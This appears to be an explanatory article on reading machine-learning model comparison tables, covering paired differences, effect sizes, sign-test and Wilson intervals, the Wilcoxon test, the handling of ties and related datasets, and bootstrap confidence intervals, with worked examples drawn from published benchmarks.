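# Reading model comparison tables: effect sizes, sign-test and bootstrap intervals, and many comparisons at once

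## What a model comparison table reports

Machine learning researchers usually test several models on the same collection of datasets and report the scores in a comparison table. In the simplest form, each row is a model, each column is a dataset, and each cell holds one number, such as the percentage of test examples the model classified correctly.

Full grids can run to thousands of numbers, so papers usually print a summary instead. For example, *Modeling Industrial ADMET Data with Multitask Networks* (Kearnes, Goldman and Pande, 2016) scored 17 models on 22 datasets from the drug company Vertex, giving 374 scores. The datasets cover properties of candidate drugs, such as solubility in water. Each score is an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing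 scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The main table reports each model's median AUC, along with a typical difference and an interval for its comparison with each of two older methods.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed the 1999–2003 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning and found that between a quarter and a half of the relevant papers used some statistical procedure for the overall comparison. The review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found statistical testing in only 16.0% of the language-model benchmarks it covered.

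### Baseline and all-pairs designs

In a baseline comparison, the researcher compares every other model with one reference model. In an all-pairs comparison, the researcher compares every model with every other. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) give an all-pairs example in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, where a five-by-five grid compares five time series classifiers on 108 datasets. Each cell shows the mean difference in accuracy between the row's model and the column's, a count of wins, ties and losses, and a p-value (defined below). Five models make ten distinct pairs, but only four comparisons if one of them is the baseline. Their software can also print a "focused" grid, with a paper's new models on one side and the established ones on the other.

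The right design depends on what the researcher wants to know. Demšar advises against testing all pairs when the only question is whether a new method beats the existing ones, and Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, also recommends choosing a reference model. The more pairs a researcher tests, the more will look different by luck alone, so statisticians correct for the number of tests.

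### Paired differences

Whatever the design, the raw material is the paired difference: one model's score minus another's on the same dataset. Suppose someone runs models A and B on 11 datasets and subtracts A's accuracy from B's. In percentage points, and sorted, the differences are

−1.2, −0.5, −0.2, +0.1, +0.3, +0.4, +0.6, +0.8, +0.9, +1.5, +4.0.

Subtracting scores within each dataset matters because datasets often differ in difficulty far more than models differ in skill. Williams notes that this pairing removes the variation in difficulty from the comparison, which generally makes a real difference easier to detect.

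B wins on 8 of the 11 datasets and ties on none, so its win fraction, which excludes ties, is 0.73. The median difference, the middle value of the sorted list, is +0.4, and the mean difference is +0.61. The mean is larger because one dataset accounts for 4.0 of the 6.7 points in the total difference. Without that dataset, the mean falls to +0.27, while the median falls only to +0.35.

Demšar distrusts averages over datasets partly for this reason, and partly because a point of accuracy on one dataset may not be worth a point on another. The median resists outliers but only partly avoids the second problem, since finding the middle difference still means ranking differences from unlike datasets on one scale. Counting wins avoids that problem altogether but ignores the size of the differences. The median can also hide large differences. It would still be +0.4 if the last value were +40 or the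 first were −40, yet a reader whose own data resemble the +4.0 dataset would want to know about the difference there.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. Williams uses Cohen's *d*, the mean of the differences divided by their standard deviation. In the example, *d* is 0.61/1.34, or about 0.45, just below the 0.5 that the psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled "medium". The median difference is also an effect size, and it conveniently stays in the units of the score.

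### The median difference is not the difference of medians

A table like the one in Kearnes and colleagues' paper prints a median score for each model, and it is tempting to subtract one from another. The result is the difference of medians, which is a separate quantity from the median difference. The two can even have opposite signs, and three datasets are enough to show it:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Median | Mean |
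|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 76.7 |
| Model B | 61 | 78 | 91 | 78 | 76.7 |
| B minus A | +1 | −2 | +1 | **+1** | 0 |

B beats A by one point on two of the three datasets and loses by two points on dataset 2, so the median difference is +1. Yet B's median score is two points below A's, because both medians fall on dataset 2 and their difference doesn't reflect B's gains on the other two. The mean of the differences, by contrast, always equals the difference of the means, which is zero here.

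The difference of medians can be much larger than the median difference in real results. Demšar reports AUCs for plain and tuned versions of C4.5, a classic decision-tree algorithm, on 14 datasets. Tuning wins on ten, loses on two and ties on two. From his figures, the median difference is 0.008, the mean difference is 0.016 and the difference of medians is about 0.035. Subtracting the two medians therefore gives a gain more than four times the typical one.

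In Kearnes and colleagues' table, one neural network is behind logistic regression, a simple linear method, on one measure and ahead on another. The network, which has a single hidden layer of 1,000 units and was trained separately for each dataset, has a median AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.758 for logistic regression. Its median is 0.010 lower, but the median difference, printed in the same row, is 0.007 in its favor. The interval for that difference is wide enough that either model could be better, so these 22 datasets do not show which one is.

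Medicine has a similar confusion between the median difference and the difference between medians. BMJ's *Middling differences* (2016) gives an example of two cough treatments that each have a median recovery time of 15 days, but a median difference of 1.0 day. Patients in two treatment groups are not paired, so the median difference is usually the median of the differences between a random member of one group and a random member of the other. Newson's *Robust confidence intervals for Hodges-Lehmann median differences* describes this statistic and also warns that it need not equal the difference between the two medians. In a comparison table, the scores are paired by dataset, so only the differences within a dataset count.

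### Consistent differences and large ones

Kearnes and colleagues report two statistics for each comparison to separate the size of a difference from its consistency. The median difference estimates how large the gap is, and the interval, which they build from the count of wins, estimates how consistently one model beats the other.

The interval in these tables is a 95% confidence interval. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, defines this as a random interval that would contain the true value in roughly 95% of repeated experiments. The 95% describes the procedure over many uses, and any single printed interval either contains the true value or does not. When an interval for a difference excludes zero, or an interval for a win fraction excludes one half, the data favour one model over the other. Some of these intervals come from formulas and others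 from computer resampling.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, such as that A and B are equally likely to win on any dataset. The p-value is calculated assuming that hypothesis, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that A and B are equal. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. This threshold is based on little more than habit. The editorial introducing the statement quotes the statistician George Cobb, who observed that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and people use it because they were taught it in college.

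Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a difference. In Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues' grid, the classifier ROCKET beats InceptionTime by 0.41 percentage points of mean accuracy, with a p-value of 0.15. H-InceptionTime, a variant of InceptionTime, beats the original by 0.33 points with a p-value of 0.049, so only the smaller gap is significant at the 0.05 level. The win fractions are similar (57% and 59%). But the p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size before comparing wins with losses, and H-InceptionTime's losses were presumably among the smaller differences.

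A model that gains a hundredth of a percentage point on nearly every dataset can have a very small p-value. Conversely, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues imagine a model with a 90% chance of a trivial loss and a 10% chance of a major gain. It would lose most of its comparisons, but many people would still choose it.

Consistent wins across datasets can be informative even when no single win is significant. In Demšar's thought experiment, algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of a thousand datasets, but never by a significant margin. Luck could hardly explain all thousand wins.

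A user can fix a practical margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter. Williams gives one percentage point of accuracy as an example and adds that the right margin depends on the starting point, since going from 5% errors to 4% removes a fifth of the errors, while going from 25% to 24% removes very few of them. With a one-point margin, B is ahead by more than the margin on two of the 11 datasets and A on one, and the other eight fall inside it. B's lead is fairly consistent but mostly too small to matter to that user.

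### What counts as one observation

A confidence interval is defined in terms of repeated experiments, but the definition doesn't specify what is repeated. The unit of replication is whatever is repeated to supply the evidence. In the running example it is the dataset, so the sample size is 11, however many test examples each dataset holds. Demšar says this explicitly and notes that the number of datasets is usually well below 30.

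What an interval describes depends on the unit it is computed over. An interval over datasets describes how B would compare with A on a new dataset of a similar kind. An interval over the test questions of one benchmark describes how the same two trained models would compare on a new question. An interval over training runs describes whether the gap would persist if both models were retrained from a different random starting point.

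*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run from one random seed as one observation and treats the checkpoints saved along the way as repeated measurements of that run. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) also counts each seed once in its confirmation experiments on two image datasets. Its training method uses random feedback signals, so the analysis first averages three random draws of the feedback for each seed. Replication across seeds measures how sensitive the results are to randomness in training, but it doesn't show how either method would perform on an untested dataset.

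Counting the wrong thing as the sample size can make a margin of error misleadingly small. In Krishnamachari's example, a network simulation records a million packets in a single run. An analyst who sets the sample size to a million gets a tiny margin of error, but the experiment was run only once. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Williams avoids it in a study of mice on video. The test set has 20,343 one-second examples, but they come from only 176 combinations of mouse and video snippet, and neighbouring seconds resemble each other. Williams therefore averages within each combination and uses a sample size of 176.

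For language models the usual temptation is to ask every question several times and pool the answers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) works out the consequence for coding problems. With *N* problems and *R* runs on each, the variance of the average score is

(1/*N*) × (σ² + μ/*R*),

where σ² measures how much the chance of success varies from problem to problem, and μ is the average run-to-run variance within a problem. More runs shrink only the second term. The first stays put until somebody adds problems. Treating all *N* × *R* answers as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (*R* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between problems. With ten runs and ρ at one half, the true interval is about 2.3 times as wide as the naive one.

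Even when a table counts the right unit, the sample size can be misleading if a few units dominate. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, studied software that finds blurs, folds and pen marks on microscope slides. Their test set has 24 slides, but four of them carry 70% of the annotated pixels, so it is statistically equivalent to about six slides. They also checked the effects of the test slides and the training run separately. An extra term in the training objective raised the F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) by 0.016, and by 0.019 in a second training run, and this gain held up in both checks. The method's difference from a rival detector did not hold up, because it was smaller than the uncertainty from having so few slides.

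All of these intervals assume that the units resemble a random sample from a larger population, which is doubtful for benchmark datasets. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that researchers often pick algorithms and settings because they do well on the datasets in the table. They would use the p-value only to describe how far apart two models are on those datasets, not to make claims about new ones. That may be too strict where the datasets were a reasonable sample of the problems a user faces, but the 11 differences above are evidence about a twelfth dataset only to the extent that it resembles the first eleven.

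## The sign test and its two intervals

In the running example, B beat A on 8 of the 11 datasets. The sign test measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a split like that. It uses only the direction of each difference.

### From wins to a p-value

Suppose that neither model is better, so that B is as likely to win as to lose on any dataset, and that the result on one dataset has no bearing on the result on another. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences of 11 wins and losses, and all of them are then equally likely. For *n* datasets, the probability of exactly *k* wins is

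C(*n*, *k*) / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* datasets out of *n*. This is the binomial distribution with probability one half.

Of the 2,048 sequences, 165 contain eight wins, 55 contain nine, 11 contain ten and one contains eleven, which makes 232 with eight or more. An equally lopsided result in A's favour would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test also counts the 232 sequences with three wins or fewer. The p-value is 464/2,048, or 0.227, which means that two equally good models would produce a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 3 in more than one table out of five.

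Wins are whole numbers, so the p-value moves in jumps. Nine wins out of 11 give 0.065 and ten give 0.012, so B would need ten wins to get below the conventional 0.05.

Demšar notes that the sign test doesn't need normally distributed differences, but it does need independent datasets. When the units are test questions that a model gets either right or wrong, the same calculation is called McNemar's exact test, and it uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that runs the exact test when there are fewer than 25 such questions and an approximation otherwise.

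### The Wilson interval for the win fraction

"Sign test interval" can mean an interval for the win fraction, which lies between 0 and 1, or one for the median difference, which is in the units of the score. Kearnes and colleagues' interval is the first kind.

To build the Wilson interval, take any candidate value *p*₀ for B's true win rate. Over *n* datasets, the observed win fraction *p̂* would scatter around *p*₀ with a standard deviation of √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*). The interval keeps every *p*₀ that lies within 1.96 of those standard deviations of *p̂*, which is to say every value that a normal-approximation test would not reject at the 0.05 level. Finding the two ends means solving a quadratic equation. With *w* wins and *z* = 1.96, the solution, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) give it in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, is

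(*w* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± (*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*)).

For 8 wins out of 11, the interval is 0.668 ± 0.234, or (0.43, 0.90), so B might lose slightly more often than it wins, or it might win nine times out of ten.

The centre, 0.668, is lower than the observed win fraction of 0.727 because the formula pulls the estimate towards one half. Agresti and Coull (1998) point out in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* that adding two wins and two losses to the data gives a win fraction close to this centre, here 10/15, or 0.667.

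The Wilson interval's pull toward one half matters most in small tables. The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives a zero-width interval for a model that wins on four out of four datasets, which wrongly implies that its true win rate is known exactly. Agresti and Coull averaged the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over all possible true proportions. The textbook interval contained the true value 64% of the time with five observations and 82% with 15, while the Wilson interval contained it between 95% and 96% of the time in both cases.

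### The interval for the median difference

The second interval is for the true median difference. It contains every value *m* that the sign test does not reject when applied to the number of differences greater than *m*. Its ends are always two of the observed differences, so they can be read from the sorted list.

The interval from the second smallest to the second largest of the 11 differences is −0.5 to +1.5. It misses the true median only if at most one difference falls below that median or at most one falls above it. Each difference is equally likely to fall on either side, so each of these two cases has probability 12/2,048. The total probability of a miss is therefore 1.2%, and the coverage is 98.8%.

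Moving in by one place at each end gives −0.2 to +0.9, with a coverage of 93.5%. No pair of sorted values gives exactly 95%, so the researcher has to choose. Penn State's *For A Median*, a page of course notes, advises aiming for at least 90% and as close to 95% as possible, which here selects the narrower interval. Anyone who wants at least 95% needs the wider one. Penn State also warns against choosing among intervals after seeing the data. Published "95%" intervals may not have exactly 95% coverage. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression* (Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues, 2018) finds the two positions with a normal approximation and rounds up. For 11 values, this rule selects the third and the ninth, which give 93.5% coverage.

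With five datasets, the full range from the worst difference to the best covers the median only 93.8% of the time, so no interval of this kind reaches 95%. *A comparison of testing and confidence interval methods for the median* suggests two ways to reach other confidence levels: interpolating between the available intervals, or dividing by an estimated standard error. *Confidence intervals based on interpolated order statistics* gives a formula for interpolating and reports that the results depend only slightly on the shape of the underlying distribution. In the running example, an interpolated 95% interval would fall between the two above, and all three contain zero.

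### Where the Wilson interval and the exact test disagree

In small tables, the Wilson interval often excludes 0.5 even when the sign test gives a p-value above 0.05. A model that wins four out of four has a Wilson interval of (0.51, 1.00) but an exact p-value of 0.125. With 16 wins out of 22, the interval is (0.52, 0.87) and the p-value is 0.052.

The cause is the normal approximation, which treats the win count as if it could take any value instead of only whole numbers. The Wilson interval excludes one half whenever the number of wins is at least

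*n*/2 + 1.96√*n*/2.

Demšar gives the same expression as a rule for declaring significance when there are many datasets. His critical values for 5 to 25 datasets are close to what it gives, but ten of the 21 have an exact two-sided p-value above 0.05, including five wins out of five (0.0625) and 16 out of 22. His worked example counts 11 wins out of 14 as significant at the 0.05 level, but the exact p-value is 0.057.

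*ECA-BLS* (2026), which proposes a new classifier and tests it on 26 datasets, still uses the rule, treating 18 wins as the threshold for statistical significance. The exact p-value for 18 wins out of 26 is 0.076, and the exact test requires 19. Some of the paper's comparisons may have well over 19 wins, but any with exactly 18 are weaker evidence than the paper suggests.

The alternative to the Wilson interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the exact binomial test and so always agrees with it on whether to rule out a win rate of one half. For 16 wins out of 22 it runs from 0.498 to 0.89, and for 8 out of 11 from 0.39 to 0.94. That guarantee makes the interval wide. Agresti and Coull found that with 15 observations it covered the true value 98% of the time on average, well above the nominal 95%. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson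 interval, or a similar Bayesian one, for samples of 40 or fewer.

Their advice concerns estimating a proportion, which the Wilson interval does well on average over all the values the proportion might take. A claim that one model beats another depends on the interval's coverage at one half, where it can fall below the nominal level. With 21 datasets, for instance, 15 wins are enough for the Wilson interval to exclude one half, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 7.8% of the time. So the interval is a good guide to how large the win fraction might be, but when its lower end is only just above 0.5, it is worth computing the exact p-value from the win count.

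### How little the test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it reaches significance when there is a real difference. The sign test has low power on typical comparison tables. The table shows how many wins the exact test requires for significance and how often a truly better model would get that many.

| Non-tied datasets | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | p-value at that count | Power if the true win rate is 70% | Power if it is 80% |
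|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | – | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 12% | 26% |
| 11 | 10 | 0.012 | 11% | 32% |
| 14 | 12 | 0.013 | 16% | 45% |
| 22 | 17 | 0.017 | 31% | 73% |
| 26 | 19 | 0.029 | 46% | 87% |
| 50 | 33 | 0.033 | 78% | 99% |

With five datasets, a model that wins on all of them gets p = 2/32 = 0.0625, so the exact two-sided test cannot reach 0.05. Most users would consider a true win rate of 70% a solid advantage, but with 22 datasets, a model with that win rate reaches significance only about 31% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes roughly 50 datasets.

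Power also rises unevenly with the number of datasets. For a model with a 70% win rate, going from 6 datasets to 11 doesn't increase it, because the exact test has to use a threshold much stricter than 0.05 at 11. At 22 datasets, requiring 16 wins, as the Wilson interval does, instead of 17 would raise the power from 31% to 49%. That is a large gain for a small rise in false positives (from 1.7% to 5.2%), and a reasonable argument for not treating 0.05 as a strict cutoff.

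Low power also makes significant results likely to overestimate a model's true win rate. With 22 datasets, significance requires at least 17 wins (77%), so a model whose true win rate is 70% can reach it only when its observed rate is too high. A non-significant result in a table of this size provides little evidence about whether the models are equally good.

### Ties

The sign test described so far leaves out datasets on which the two models tie, but researchers disagree about this. Demšar argues that a tie is evidence for the null hypothesis, so the analyst should split the ties evenly between the models, ignoring one if their number is odd. *ECA-BLS* does the same. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI systems on recovering the idea of a research paper from its bibliography, discards ties because they don't show which system is better. Its multi-agent system had 343 wins,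 160 losses and 140 ties, so the test uses only the 503 papers that had a winner.

Whether ties are dropped or split can determine whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. In Demšar's comparison of plain and tuned decision trees, the tuned trees have ten wins, two losses and two ties. Dropping the ties gives 10 wins out of 12 and p = 0.039, while splitting them evenly gives 11 out of 14 and p = 0.057.

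Dropping ties seems right for the p-value. If the models are equally good, the datasets with a winner split evenly on average, however many ties there are, so the test still has its stated error rate. Splitting the ties makes the p-value too large, because it counts them in *n* as though they could have gone either way, when they contribute no randomness.

An analyst who wants ties to count can give each one half credit and adjust the variance. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does this for comparisons between chat assistants. With *W* wins and *T* ties in *n* comparisons, the win rate is *p̂* = (*W* + *T*/2)/*n*, and the variance of a single comparison is

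(*W* + *T*/4)/*n* − *p̂*².

For the counts from *Reconstruction*, this gives a win rate of 0.64 with a standard error of 0.017. Treating the split ties as ordinary wins and losses would give a standard error of 0.019. Without the ties, the win fraction is 0.68. Both 0.64 and 0.68 are valid, but they measure different things, so a table should make clear which one it shows.

Demšar does have a point, because ties show how often the choice of model matters. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) illustrates this well with experiments on coding agents. A harness is the software around a coding model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Lewis kept the model fixed and compared two configurations of one harness. The control passed the model the full history of its work. The treatment shortened older tool output as the model's context window filled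 up, and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Each task's score was the share of the required failing tests that the model's patch made pass.

On 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks with a small context window, the treatment scored higher on 84, lower on 13 and the same on 219. The win fraction, which leaves out ties, is 0.87, and the p-value is below 0.0001, but the treatment did better on only 27% of all the tasks. Anyone deciding whether to switch would want all three counts.

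### Related datasets

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose a table has 22 datasets and B wins on 16, but the datasets are 11 pairs of near-copies, and B wins both members of eight pairs and loses both members of three. The evidence is then no better than 8 wins out of 11. Counting each pair once raises the p-value from 0.052 to 0.227 and widens the Wilson interval from (0.52, 0.87) to (0.43, 0.90).

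Lewis's tasks have this problem because many come from the same software repositories. A harness that does well on one task in a repository may do well on the others for the same reason. Lewis therefore ran a second sign test, averaging the differences within each repository and counting each repository once. The table gives the p-values from both tests, uncorrected for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | Tasks: higher, lower, tied | p-value by task | p-value by repository |
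|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, small window | 42, 6, 121 | < 0.0001 | 0.016 |
| SWE-bench Pro, small window | 84, 13, 219 | < 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| FeatureBench, small window | 47, 9, 127 | < 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| FeatureBench, large window | 61, 26, 96 | 0.00022 | 0.0963 |

The first three results still hold, although the evidence on SWE-bench Verified looks much weaker. Its 169 tasks come from 11 repositories. The treatment tied with the baseline in four and scored higher in the other seven. With only seven untied repositories, the sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.016.

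In the last row, the treatment's advantage on FeatureBench with a large window looks very strong when tested by task but is not significant at the 0.05 level when tested by repository. The average score rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, so there may well be a real effect, but 22 repositories are too few for a sign test to establish it. The row also compares an older version of the treatment with a newer control. Lewis treats the task-level test as primary and the repository-level test as a check, but the repository-level test seems the better guide to how the harness would do on new repositories.

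Averaging within groups has a drawback too, since a repository with two tasks then counts as much as one with fifty. Another option is to redraw whole groups at random, which Lewis also does for the intervals around the average gain.

### What the Wilcoxon signed-rank test adds and assumes

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test keeps some of the size information that the sign test discards. It ranks the differences by absolute size, from smallest to largest, and compares the total rank of the wins with that of the losses.

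In the running example, the three losses (−0.2, −0.5 and −1.2) have ranks 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 16. The eight wins have the remaining ranks, which add up to 50. If every rank were equally likely to belong to a win or a loss, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be p = 0.147, which is lower than the sign test's 0.227 but still far from significant. The +4.0 dataset has the highest rank, 11, and would have the same rank if the gain were +1.6, so outliers affect this test much less than they affect an average.

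Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test over the sign test for comparing two classifiers because it is considerably more powerful. In his decision-tree example, the rank sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant at 0.05 because the smaller sum is below the critical value of 21. The sign test gave only a borderline result on the same data. However, the Wilcoxon test assumes that a larger difference on one dataset counts for more than a smaller one on another. Demšar also warns against rounding the scores first, because this creates ties and reduces the test's power.

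The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis, which papers often leave out. Lathuilière and colleagues, for example, describe it as a test of whether the median difference is zero, which is accurate only if the distribution is symmetric.

Suppose B beats A on 12 datasets by less than half a point each time and loses on 12 others by more than a point each time. The sign test gives p = 1 because wins and losses are equal in number, and the data are consistent with a true median difference of zero. But the losses have all the highest ranks, so the Wilcoxon p-value is about 0.04. B's losses really are larger than its gains, but the Wilcoxon result is not evidence about the median. Lewis chose the sign test partly because the hypothesis was about direction and nothing guaranteed that gains and losses would have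 matching distributions.

If one model wins on every dataset, the Wilcoxon test gives exactly the same p-value as the sign test, so with five datasets it still cannot get below 0.0625. The test can also miss a modest gain on a slightly larger table. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model build simple predictors for published scientific tasks, and scored them on a scale where 0 is a trivial guess and 1 matches the published deep learning method. On nine tasks, a five-hour budget raised the average score to 0.96, from 0.88 for a single 30-minute attempt, but the gain was not significant (Wilcoxon p = 0.16 after correction for four comparisons). On the same nine tasks, taking away all the training data cut the median score from 0.88 to 0.17, and that much larger change was significant (p = 0.039 after correction).

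## Bootstrap intervals for the size of a difference

Reading an interval off the sorted list of differences works for the median but for few other statistics. A researcher may also want an interval for a mean difference, a gap in F1 score or a ratio of running times, and many such statistics have no convenient formula for one. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, handles them all the same way. It treats the observed datasets as if they were the whole population, draws new samples from them by computer, and measures how much the statistic varies across those samples.

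### The procedure

For *n* paired differences, the steps are:

1. Compute the statistic, such as the median, on the observed differences.
2. Draw *n* of the differences at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. This is one resample.
3. Compute the same statistic on the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

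Krishnamachari typically uses 10,000 resamples, while Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, considers 1,000 to 5,000 enough for a 95% interval. F1 and some other scores are not averages over test examples, so they have no per-example differences to resample. Bestgen therefore resamples the test examples, scores both systems on the same resample to keep the comparison paired, and subtracts one score from the other.

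We can calculate the exact bootstrap distribution of the median of the 11 differences in the running example without a computer. The median of a resample is at or below the *k*th smallest observed difference whenever at least six of the 11 draws come from the *k* smallest. Each draw does so with probability *k*/11, so the binomial formula gives the probability that at least six do.

| Observed difference | Chance that a resample has this median | Chance of this median or a lower one |
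|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| −0.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| −0.2 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| +0.1 | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| +0.3 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| +0.4 | 24.3% | 62.1% |
| +0.6 | 20.6% | 82.7% |
| +0.8 | 12.2% | 94.9% |
| +0.9 | 4.4% | 99.3% |
| +1.5 | 0.7% | 99.98% |
| +4.0 | 0.02% | 100% |

The 2.5th percentile falls at the third value, because 0.7% of resamples have a median at or below the second value and 5.1% have one at or below the third. By symmetry, the 97.5th percentile falls at the ninth. The interval is therefore −0.2 to +0.9, the same as the narrower of the two sign-test intervals, so its exact coverage is also 93.5%. More resamples would not bring the coverage closer to 95%, because the table already gives the result for infinitely many.

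### How one dataset can dominate the mean

The mean of a resample depends heavily on how often the +4.0 dataset turns up. It is missing from 35% of resamples, appears once in 39%, twice in 19% and at least three times in 7%. Each extra copy raises the mean by about a third of a point.

The 95% percentile interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.06 to +1.44. Nearly all the resamples with means above the upper end contain the +4.0 dataset at least three times. Without that dataset, the interval would be about −0.19 to +0.71. The interval for the median would stay the same even if the +4.0 were +40.

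### The bias-corrected and accelerated version

The percentile method is least reliable when the resampled differences are lopsided around the observed difference. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap uses the same resamples but applies a bias correction and an acceleration value to choose different percentiles as the ends of the interval.

The bias correction, *z*₀, depends on the share of resampled values that fall below the observed value. If that share is exactly one half, *z*₀ is zero. If it is larger, the statistic probably tends to come out too low, so both ends move up. The acceleration, *a*, allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. To estimate it, the analyst leaves out each unit in turn and recomputes the statistic. If *d*ᵢ is the average of these leave-one-out values minus the *i*th of them, then

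*a* = Σ*d*ᵢ³ / (6 (Σ*d*ᵢ²)^(3/2)).

Each end of the interval then sits at the percentile

Φ(*z*₀ + (*z*₀ + *z*)/(1 − *a*(*z*₀ + *z*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper. When *z*₀ and *a* are both zero, this gives back the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For the mean of the 11 differences, both *z*₀ and *a* are about 0.07. The BCa interval therefore uses roughly the 5th and 99th percentiles, and it sits higher than the plain percentile interval:

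| Method for the mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| *t* interval (mean ± 2.23 standard errors) | −0.29 to +1.51 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −0.06 to +1.44 |
| BCa bootstrap | +0.04 to +1.66 |

Only the BCa interval excludes zero, although all three intervals use the same 11 numbers. Bestgen describes BCa as quite accurate even for skewed data, except when the sample is very small, and 11 datasets with one outlier come close to that exception. It would be unwise to base a claim on whether one of these intervals excludes zero.

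BCa is also awkward for the median, because the interval depends on how the software counts the many resamples whose median is exactly the observed +0.4. If it counts only the resamples below +0.4, it gets a share of 37.9% and an interval of −0.5 to +0.8. If it also counts half of the ties, the share is 50% and the interval is again −0.2 to +0.9.

### What to redraw

A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation in what is resampled, so researchers have to resample whatever the interval should generalise over. Two studies from 2026 made different choices about what to resample.

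*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares harnesses for language-model agents that build machine-learning systems. The agents worked on tasks from past data science competitions, and one score was the percentage of human entries they beat. For each task, the bootstrap redraws the available runs and averages them. It then averages over the tasks, which stay the same in every resample.

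One experiment compared four rules for searching through candidate solutions on 29 tasks. The largest gap was 2.71 percentile points, between a rule that balanced promising solutions against little-explored ones and a lower-scoring rule that made independent attempts and kept the best. The bootstrap interval for this gap is −1.44 to +6.60, so rerunning the same 29 tasks could plausibly reverse the order. The interval does not account for how the gap might change with different tasks.

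Utsha, Mostafa and colleagues (2026), in *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks*, converted networks, such as protein interactions and friendships, into text that small language models could use to answer questions about them. Their main benchmark has 1,239 questions on eight networks. To pool an effect across networks, they bootstrap at two levels, first redrawing the eight networks with replacement, then redrawing the predictions within each network drawn.

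This matters because the benefit of their text format varies by network. In 18 of 24 combinations of network and model, it beat a plain list of connections written as sentences. All six losses came from three sparse citation and co-authorship networks, so a resample that draws those three often will show a smaller advantage. The two-level interval therefore allows for new networks as well as new questions, provided the new networks resemble the eight tested. Because eight networks are few to resample, the researchers also report a *t* interval over the eight network averages.

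For a single network, the bootstrap redraws only the predictions. With the new format, the models answered 75.6% of questions about the yeast protein network correctly (interval 72.3% to 78.9%). This interval shows how much the accuracy might vary with other questions about the same network.

The paper apparently doesn't use the two-level method for every pooled figure. The accuracy over all eight networks is 70.6%, with an interval of 69.4% to 71.9%. Two models and two sizes of network excerpt give 4,956 predictions, and treating those as independent would produce an interval of almost exactly this width.

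### Too few units

With three training runs, there are only ten distinct bootstrap resamples. A resample consists entirely of the worst run with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the best run. Since 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the 95% percentile interval for the mean runs from the worst run to the best. If the scores are distributed symmetrically, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

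Ten runs are better but still too few to reach the stated 95% coverage. For roughly normal scores, the percentile interval is about 18% narrower than the *t* interval, and its coverage is about 90%. The bootstrap slightly underestimates the spread because it measures deviations from the sample's own mean, and it doesn't widen the interval to allow for uncertainty about the spread. da Costa and Modenesi (2026) state in *GRAPHNETZ*, a benchmarking tool for neural networks that process graphs, that the two intervals coincide for near-normal scores at ten runs, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise.

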